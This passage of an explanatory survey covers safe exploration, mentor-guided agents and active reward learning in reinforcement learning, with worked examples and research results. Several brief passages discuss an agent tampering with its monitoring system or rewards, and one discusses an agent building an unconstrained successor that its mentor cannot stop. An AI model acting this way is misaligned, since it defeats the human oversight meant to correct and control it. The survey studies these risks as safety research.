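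Deciding whether a sufficiently safe plan exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that the agent can check quickly. As a result, the agent rejects some plans that are safe enough. In one small example, it treated a 20% chance of being unable to return as 40%. They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of its beliefs about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

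| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

With no requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A 98% requirement more than doubled what it learned, and lowering the requirement to 70% increased that almost fivefold. Requiring certainty made exploration impossible. These results come from one area, and the best requirement would depend on the terrain and the cost of losing a rover.

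The rover also had unusually good information. It started with a height map made from orbit, and it could measure slopes from a distance before driving onto them. An agent that can detect a trap only by entering it would have to rely on its prior. Even with a 98% chance of returning from each trip, an agent would have only a 36% chance of returning from all of 50 trips if the risks were independent. The requirement also concerns only the agent's own return, so a rover that crushed something valuable on the way home would still satisfy it.

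### Budgets and shields

If designers can put a number on harm, they can limit it directly. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its expected reward subject to

expected total harm ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Moldovan and Abbeel solve a problem of this form, with a lower limit on the chance of return instead of an upper limit on harm. When the environment is known, standard methods can find the best policy efficiently. That policy often involves chance. If a fast route has an expected harm of 4, a slow one has none, and the budget is 1, the agent can stay within its budget by taking the fast route a quarter of the time. Moldovan and Abbeel found that such randomness sometimes made their agent wander, so they had it choose the safest of the actions its policy allowed.

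A budget for expected harm permits rare disasters. The earlier test, which did 20 of damage with probability 0.2, had an expected harm of 4. A test that does 4,000 of damage with probability 0.001 has the same expected harm, so a budget of 4 allows either, although the second might destroy the whole plant. An insurer covering thousands of independent plants might reasonably treat the two tests alike, but an owner with only one plant can't offset its loss with the many times the test did no damage.

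Designers can deal with this by adding a separate limit on the probability of disaster. A limit of 0.0001 would rule out the second test. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows several such constraints. In either case, the agent has to know the risks before it acts, and rare disasters are the hardest to learn about from experience. An agent that ran the second test 1,000 times would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the disaster. The agent also gives up every experiment that would break the limits, even if the result would be very valuable.

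A shield is a separate check that blocks dangerous actions just before the agent takes them. The agent can use any learning method to choose among the remaining actions. With a correct model of the environment, the shield can calculate the risk of each action and reliably enforce a limit, but someone must already have that model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that starts without knowledge of the dangers and learns during training to distinguish safe from unsafe combinations of states and actions. In experiments, it reduced safety violations during training by about 50% compared with other methods for safe exploration. This reduction is useful where some violations are tolerable, but it would not be enough where a single violation is a disaster, because the shield can offer little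 protection at first.

### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check for cases where nobody knows which model is correct. Suppose an agent has three hypotheses about an action it is considering.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
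| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is 0.077. If C is true, the real risk is more than eleven times as high. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that is still plausible. The agent ranks all the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that hypothesis and those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the agent keeps A and B but drops C, because C's probability of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total, which is 1. The estimated risk is then 0.10. With α = 0.04, it keeps C as well, and the estimate rises to 0.90. The agent rejects the action if the estimate is above a chosen threshold.

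If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the real probability of harm is never higher than the estimate. Evidence can count against the true hypothesis by chance, but the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above α and the agent never drops the hypothesis. This guarantee holds even when the agent's earlier results influence which actions it takes next. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm (C in the example), but its guarantee requires independent observations and begins only after an unknown number of them.

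To set α, designers need to know that the true hypothesis is among those considered, and roughly how low its prior might be. If the prior is at least 0.2 and they accept a δ of 0.05, α has to be below 0.01. If the prior could be as low as one in a million, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the agent will have to take seriously almost any danger that it hasn't ruled out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-option bandit that exploded if a reward was too high, representing a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With a low α, there were few explosions, but the agent rejected almost every action and earned little. Explosions were frequent with a high α. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as using the average probability of harm. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the method to the average,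 apart from the guarantee.

The threshold mattered too. Even a check that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per step. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the total below 1%, it would have to limit the risk to about 0.04% per step.

Considering the worst plausible hypothesis can help when the agent is unsure what counts as harm. Harm might be what actually happens to people, or it might be whatever the monitoring system records. Past data can't distinguish these two hypotheses as long as the monitoring has worked. If α is low enough, the agent will probably keep both. It will then avoid tampering with the monitoring system, provided tampering is harmful under the first hypothesis.

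Unlike SafeOpt, this method cannot choose experiments to expand what the agent may do. As with a dogmatic prior, the agent may never discover that a harmless action is safe, because the check stops it from trying it. Here even a false hypothesis with a small posterior can block the action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

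## Asking a mentor instead of experimenting

An agent can learn from one demonstration what it could not safely find out alone. In the earlier choice between two irreversible actions, the agent could learn which was right by trying one, but by then it was too late to use the answer. If a mentor who knows the right action takes the first step, the agent can watch and then repeat it. The mentor doesn't have to explain the choice. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to specify formally, which makes having a person act in the agent's place attractive.

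An agent that never asks a mentor has to explore alone or stay with what it knows, but asking every time takes up all the mentor's time and keeps the agent from doing better than the mentor. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that make an agent ask often enough to stay safe, but less often as it learns. The mentor in these schemes shows the agent what to do rather than telling it what people want.

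### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent can take each step itself or delegate it to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees what the advisor did and what happened next. Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, takes one of the best long-term actions with probability greater than some fixed ε. Since ε can be as low as 1%, a sane advisor may otherwise perform badly.

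The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis from its posterior and plans the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

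Suppose a rover reaches a fork and has two hypotheses. Under the first, there is a pit on the left and the advisor always goes right, and under the second, the pit is on the right and the advisor always goes left. The rover samples the first hypothesis and plans to go right. But the advisor would never go right under the second hypothesis, so the rover delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor goes right, which rules out the second hypothesis, and from then on the rover can take that turn by itself.

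Kosoy's guarantee depends on the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead it takes into account. The limit on lost reward grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the limit on delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on lost reward grows only 1,000-fold, so it shrinks to a tenth of its former share of the total, while the limit on delegations grows tenfold. The loss is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up doing far better than its advisor, which it could not do by always delegating. Where no action is dangerous, even somebody acting at random can count as a sane advisor.

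The proof requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. The limit on lost reward grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 makes it more than a thousand times larger. The guarantee is therefore of little use to an agent that starts with a very large number of hypotheses.

A sane advisor may also be hard to find. In an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy conceded that the requirement was unrealistic for humans, because it assumed an advisor who could already avoid any catastrophe. That assumption ruled out the application Kosoy ultimately cared about, using AI to mitigate catastrophes. The post did allow for "corrupt" states, in which both the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable. According to *New paper* (2019), an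 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the agent can then avoid any tampering with its rewards or advice, under certain assumptions. The announcement also mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee for a much larger class of environments, all those that a computer could simulate. Like their earlier agent Inq, Mentee is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. But it explores only by giving control to a mentor, so the information it counts is about the mentor's policy as well as the environment. Its probability of deferring at each step is

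Σ over m, Σ over k from 0 to m − 1 of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)},

where G(m, k) is the information gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps under the mentor, and η is a constant. Including these recent expectations gives the mentor a reasonable chance of staying in control for all m steps. Each m contributes m terms, so the probability can't exceed 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

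When Mentee isn't deferring, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of deferring tends to 0 and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. As with BayesExp, the agent eventually has little left to learn, so it has little reason to defer. By then Mentee can accurately predict the reward from following the mentor and from acting on its own, so it would notice if its own policy were worse. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything, so the destruction theorem doesn't apply.

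Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the same 100-cell grid where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling fell into traps. Once an agent entered a trap, it received a reward of −30 on every later step. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor or any of the other three agents. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

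The mentor helped Mentee stay safe but contributed almost no skill, so Mentee must have worked out for itself how to earn rewards. But the test was favourable, because the mentor knew every trap and Mentee started with hypotheses that fitted the grid exactly. Using a mentor who had overlooked one trap in twenty would have better tested how the method might work elsewhere.

Cohen and colleagues admit that Mentee is safe only in how it explores. It can still destroy itself by acting on what it has learned, if it generalizes badly. Suppose a pump's usual setting has a value of 0.6. Mentee assigns a 90% probability to a higher setting having a value of 0.8, and 10% to it wrecking the pump, for a value of 0. The higher setting has an expected value of 0.72, so Mentee chooses it despite the risk. Its rule for deferring to the mentor may not help, because watching a mentor who never uses the higher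 setting might reveal nothing about what that setting does.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) changed how the agent acts when it is not deferring. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those hypotheses. With β = 0.95, the agent at the pump keeps both hypotheses. The higher setting then has a worst-case value of 0 and the usual setting 0.6, so the agent stays with the usual setting. With β = 0.8, it would keep only the more probable hypothesis and raise the setting.

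To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates how much reward it would get by following that mentor in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the two values are 0.8 and 0.5 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It always defers if its worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to 0 and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, as long as the truth is among its hypotheses and the real rewards stay above some positive minimum.

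They also prove a safety result called the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. For any limit on the complexity of events, designers can choose the agent's hypotheses and β so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will never be the first to cause an event within that limit. The mentor may still cause one first. The designers don't need to know which events are dangerous or how to define them.

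A hypothesis like the one in a dogmatic prior shows why pessimism can have this effect. Suppose one hypothesis agrees with the truth until the pressure in the pump first passes 200 bar, and predicts a reward of 0 forever after. No observation before then can distinguish it from the truth, so if it starts with a thousandth of the true hypothesis's probability, it will still have a thousandth of it after years at lower pressure. A high enough β will make the agent take it into account. Unlike an agent with a dogmatic prior, this agent can discard the hypothesis if the mentor raises the pressure past 200 bar and the rewards continue.

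Designers could instead have a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the person can recognize risks as they arise, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they doubt that people would always recognize the risks, as do Cohen and Hutter. An operator might not realize that an elaborate sequence of valve movements will burst a pipe, yet never carry out that sequence personally. This operator would be a poor supervisor but could still be a safe mentor, because the pessimistic agent relies on the mentor's actions and doesn't need the mentor to notice the danger.

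This protection does not cover dangers in the mentor's own routine. If the operator's normal way of running the pump is slowly corroding it, the agent may learn to run it the same way. Once the mentor has caused an accident, the theorem also no longer rules out the agent causing another of the same kind. The method is also an idealization. Cohen and Hutter say they can't ensure that the calculations are tractable in general, though they hope approximations will preserve the results.

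### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian hypotheses about the world. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If the payoff is 0.999 in every round, the average is also 0.999, but the product over 1,000 rounds is about 0.37.

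The agent never sees its payoffs, which are its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, because in practice one learns only whether a catastrophe happened. It has to rely on the mentor and on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent copies an action the mentor took in a different situation, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's action in the current situation would give by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

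Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Their proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in the next section. The other action carries a slight risk that rises towards the middle of the section.

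For example, suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 equal sections between 0 and 1. The wrong action then has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 0.0025% chance on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times over a million rounds has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections. If it guesses there, it will choose wrongly in about 45% of all rounds. Although each mistake is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

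The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. In the example, any combination is possible across the 10,000 sections, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and in the proof it can grow without limit as the run gets longer. The class of mentors who act whenever a reading is above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because no such mentor would act on the lower of two readings but not the higher.

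A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary could force the best possible learner to make. This condition is stricter, and even the class of thresholds fails it.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action and the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take that action. The random questions limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the других questions limit how dangerous each departure can be. Plaut and colleagues prove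 that as the planned number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks tends to 0, as does the difference between its total probability of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

This guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so even rare errors by the mentor matter. The risk from these errors builds up over the rounds in the same way, and an agent that matched such a mentor would be no safer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide an almost completely safe mentor for it.

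Consistent errors can do more damage than random ones. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated agents that learned from an expert's data. At worst, an expert who chose at random among the wrong actions gave no benefit. An adversarial expert who rarely showed the best outcome made the agent do worse than it would have without any data, because the data led it to believe it was in a different world.

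An agent need not accept every answer it gets. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies an agent that learns to correct an expert's answers. In the paper's bound on regret, the part due to judging those answers depends on how many the agent requests, not on the total number of rounds. But an agent can learn to correct a mentor only if it finds out which answers were wrong, and it may find out only once if a wrong answer leads to irreparable harm.

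### Earning rewards as well

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and other colleagues extended the result to environments where the agent also has to earn rewards and its actions can permanently change which states it can reach. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent enters a dead end on its first step, the reward it misses on every later step counts against it, though it could still be asymptotically optimal.

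The agent still follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. If the mentor's policy meets the conditions, the lost reward and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps T.

The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on them, so the earlier guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. The proof then uses payoffs that reflect the probability of moving to particular states. An agent that does well on all of these reaches nearly the same states as the mentor with nearly the same probabilities, so it earns nearly the same reward.

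Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice. But it guarantees only that the agent will come close to the mentor's performance, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance even with a mediocre advisor.

The number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The figures below come from this formula, with constants left out.

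| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps on which the agent asks | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so for most practical purposes the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever stop needing the mentor. The researchers acknowledge that the growth is only barely slower than T when n is large. The difficulty arises partly because their agent learns only by asking, and they suggest that giving it recorded data at the start could avoid many questions.

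The agent also has to judge correctly which states are similar. The researchers give the example of spots on an X-ray measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer rises abruptly above 3 mm, an agent that compares only the sizes will treat the second spot as familiar and won't ask the mentor about it. Their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem. An imperfect detector could fail when the agent most needs to ask.

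### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) made AIXI cautious by giving it a prior that allows for rewards as low as −L, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to the real rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Suppose L is 100 and the agent at the pump thinks there is a 1% chance that the higher setting will bring −100 forever. That setting then has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 100 ≈ −0.21, so the agent keeps the usual setting, which has a value of 0.6.

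The agent normally maximizes expected value, without planning for the worst case. A safety trigger gives a mentor control of the next step if the highest expected value the agent can find is −1 or less. The agent also starts spells of mentoring at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. It picks the mentor at random if it has several, and the spell lasts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, these spells would take up about 19% of the agent's time around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth.

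Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem limits how often the agent does worse than its best mentor, excluding mentors it has almost no chance of choosing. For any margin, however small, the expected number of steps on which the agent's value is lower by at least that margin grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps, so the share of such steps tends to 0. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent would eventually match one mentor, not how quickly.

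The safety theorem uses a measure of novelty. A moment counts as novel if a short program reading the agent's history would stop exactly there, such as a program that stops the first time the pressure passes 200 bar. The agent's prior includes worlds in which everything is normal until such a program stops and every later reward is −L. Shorter programs get more weight, and nothing in the past can count against these worlds. If they have a total probability p, the agent's expected value is at most

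(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough for a mentor to take over.

The theorem proves that at sufficiently novel moments the agent's own policy never acts, and that it never takes an action that would create such a moment. It follows that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes some event and C is a constant, the agent's own policy will not bring about that event until a mentor has done so.

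Ebtekar and Cohen's result also covers events that have happened before, which gives some protection against mentor errors. The agent's own policy can cause the nth occurrence of an event only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K − C).

If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed for the first occurrence, the agent's own policy can't cause the event until mentors have caused it at least 36 times. A single accident by a mentor would therefore not make the agent treat accidents as normal.

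However, the required L doubles with every extra bit. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, and covering every event that such a program can recognize would take an L of more than 10³⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on how often the safety trigger calls a mentor grows in proportion to L, and parts of their limit on lost reward grow even faster. At that size, neither limit would be useful over a realistic run. These are upper limits and the agent might do much better, but the two theorems give little assurance that it could both be safe from complicated dangers and need little help. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to establish whether a workable balance exists. Such experiments would need to approximate the agent, because it is not computable as defined.

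They also note that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the safety result may prevent it from achieving anything that is beyond all its mentors. More adventurous mentors would help, but only if somebody could establish that they were safe. A mentor may also have to take over after a long series of actions by the agent, in a situation the mentor would never have got into by itself. The agent might even have built a successor without the same constraints, which the mentor could be powerless to stop.

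### When the mentor is busy or absent

If an agent knows the price of a mentor's time, it can compare that price with the value of the advice. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent estimates how much the advice would improve its next decision, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the price. Suppose the price is 1, the estimate is 2 and the margin is 1.5. The agent doesn't ask, because the advice might be worth only 0.5, even though it might be worth 3.5.

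If the margins are correct, the agent never asks when the burden of asking outweighs the value of the advice, and it loses less than twice the margin each time it skips a question it should have asked. But the paper notes that this result does not limit the loss over a whole run. The rule is also risky where mistakes are permanent. The less the agent knows about a situation, the larger the margin is likely to be, so it may ask least in unfamiliar situations. Adding the margin instead of subtracting it would make the agent ask more in those situations, but would take up more of the mentor's time.

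Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent with no mentor, because a capable one can be costly or impractical at scale. The agent can abstain from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations but may behave unpredictably elsewhere, and it gradually learns where acting is worthwhile. If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret per round tends to 0. If every situation is far from what it knows, Plaut proves that no such guarantee is possible, because there is no safe place to begin exploring. The agent also needs abstaining to be safe, as it is for a program that can leave a difficult X-ray for a doctor, but not for a self-driving car that would have to stop steering on a motorway.

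## Learning what people want by asking them

An agent that copies a mentor may not learn what the mentor was trying to achieve. If it watches someone carry coffee around the edge of a desk with a laptop on it, it can't tell whether they were avoiding the laptop or just taking their usual path, and the difference will matter when the laptop is moved. The agent can find out more by asking. In active reward learning, it assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have, asks the question it expects to be most useful, and uses the answer to update those probabilities.

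### From an answer to a belief

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a robot that scores each course of movement by

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a feature, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and each weight w expresses how much the person cares about that feature. The designers supply the features and the robot learns the weights. It shows the person two courses of movement, A and B, and asks which they prefer.

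To learn from the reply, the robot also needs a model of how people answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))],

where β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never make a mistake. Researchers use the same idea, called the Boltzmann model, for demonstrations, which they treat as choices among everything the person could have done.

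Suppose β is 1 and a robot carrying coffee considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, the person mainly wants speed, and a short route past the laptop is 2 units better than a long route around it. Under the second, the person mainly wants to protect the laptop, and the long route is 2 units better. The robot asks which route to take, and the person picks the long one. Someone who wanted speed would make that choice with probability 0.12, and someone who wanted to protect the laptop would make it with probability 0.88, so the robot's probability that the person mainly wants to protect the laptop rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The robot's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits whichever route the person picks, so the question has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits.

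If the routes were so similar that one reward function scored the first only 0.2 units higher and the other scored the second only 0.2 units higher, the person would choose almost at random and the answer would yield about 0.007 bits. If both reward functions scored the same route higher by the same amount, the answer would be equally probable under both and would yield no information.

### Which question to ask

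An older rule, volume removal, gives different results. When the agent updates on an answer, its probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them, and volume removal picks the question with the largest expected shortfall. For a choice between A and B, the expected shortfall is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) and P(B) are the agent's overall probabilities that the person will choose A or B.

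| Question about the two routes | Chance of picking the short route (speed / laptop) | Information gain in bits | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions disagree by 2 each way | 88% / 12% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Reward functions disagree by 0.2 each way | 55% / 45% | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| The two routes are identical | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both favour the short route by 2 | 88% / 88% | 0 | 0.21 |

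Volume removal depends only on how unpredictable the answer is to the agent, so it gives the top three questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score under this measure. Information gain also accounts for how unsure the person would be, so an agent that maximizes it looks for questions whose answers it can't predict but the person can give confidently. It would not ask whether somebody prefers to merge onto a motorway at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, even if the answer would divide its hypotheses exactly in half.

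Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The robot could score each question by its information gain minus a penalty for the time it takes the person to answer, and stop when no question scores above zero. But someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

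Demonstrations can reduce the number of questions a robot needs to ask. In three simulated tasks, a robot that started with one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a robot without a demonstration learned from 20 to 35. However, three demonstrations were worse than one on the task that would be hardest for people to demonstrate well. The extra demonstrations made the robot more confident in the wrong weights, and it then had to use its questions to correct them.

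Finding a good question also takes time. Some participants in another of Bıyık and colleagues' studies complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each one. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) speed this up by having the agent choose several questions at once, which also lets several people answer in parallel. As with other batch designs, the agent needs more questions overall. It also has to choose questions that differ, since the most informative ones may be nearly identical.

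### Asking only what affects the choice

Like any other experiment, a question can be informative without affecting what the agent should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that gathers food for somebody whose tastes it doesn't know. The foods are an apple, a cherry, a pear and corn. The robot has time for only four moves, and only two routes could be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. An agent that tried to learn the whole reward function equally well would ask about all four foods.

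Lindner and colleagues' agent first draws several reward functions from its posterior and finds the best policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward it is most uncertain about, and asks the question it expects to reveal most about that difference. They considered having the agent ask about which policy is best, but it could then spend questions on comparing two almost equal policies, where the answer matters little. They wanted to avoid the mistake made by the agent that looked up a coin instead of a more important biased bit.

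The method was tested on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The table shows the regret after 20 questions, compared with a policy trained on the true reward function.

| How the agent chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
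| Most information about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, but with candidate policies fixed at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Seeking information about the whole reward function was no better than asking questions at random. The new method did much better because it concentrated on the parts of the corridor that the robot might use, although it did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall. It needed about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the other methods. On a set of standard movement tasks with neural networks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few.

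These savings depend on the agent staying in the same environment. If somebody removes the wall that kept the pear out of reach, the food-gathering robot won't know how much the person likes pears. Lindner and colleagues note that a method designed for one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward function for others.

### Asking before acting

Designers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves well in training, but this doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns the process into a series of questions. The agent presents a few candidate reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

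The agent treats the designer's choice as evidence about the true reward function, rather than adopting the chosen candidate as its own. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that the agent works out how it would behave under each candidate, then uses the designer's choice to update its probabilities for the possible true reward functions. It picks the next question that it expects to be most informative, without planning further ahead. In Mindermann and colleagues' tests, this method did much better in new environments than an earlier one that inferred the true reward function from a single design. The designer could also compare simple linear reward functions while the agent inferred a more complicated true one.

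For example, one candidate function for the garage robot might give a point for every box removed, while another might also subtract five points for anything broken. If nothing in the training garage can break, both lead to the same behaviour and the designer has no reason to prefer either. The agent therefore stays unsure whether breakages matter and can be careful when it first encounters a vase. If the designer had settled on the simpler function by trial and error, the agent would have had no sign that anything was missing.

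Another way to learn about situations outside training is to imagine them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the agent generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to judge, learns a reward function from their judgements, and only then acts. The method, called ReQueST, looks for four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour whose reward the agent is most uncertain about
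- behaviour that the agent predicts will earn a high reward, which exposes cases where it has mistaken something bad for something good
- behaviour that it predicts will earn a low reward, which lets people judge dangerous outcomes that never occurred
- behaviour unlike what it has already shown, whatever its predicted reward

In the paper's experiments, final performance was at least twice that of methods adapted from earlier work, and the reward functions still worked when the agent started from different situations.

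*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) explains why it can be important to show people bad behaviour. If a safety filter removes bad movements before people see them, people never get to reject them, and a reward function learned from the rest rates such behaviour too highly. It would be unsafe for a real robot to carry out every movement it might ask about, so the researchers showed the movements in simulation. People can judge only the dangers that the simulation includes.

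### Asking while acting

Sometimes the agent has to start work before it knows everything the person wants. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game, in which a person and an agent act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to produce responses that people rate highly. Rewarding each response separately discourages the assistant from asking questions, because a question may get a lower rating than a confident guess. In an assistance game, the agent is rewarded for achieving what the person wants, so it can gain by asking first.

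Asking also takes up the person's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives the agent the reward

progress towards the person's goal − cost to the person,

where the cost includes reading questions, writing answers and suffering wrong actions.

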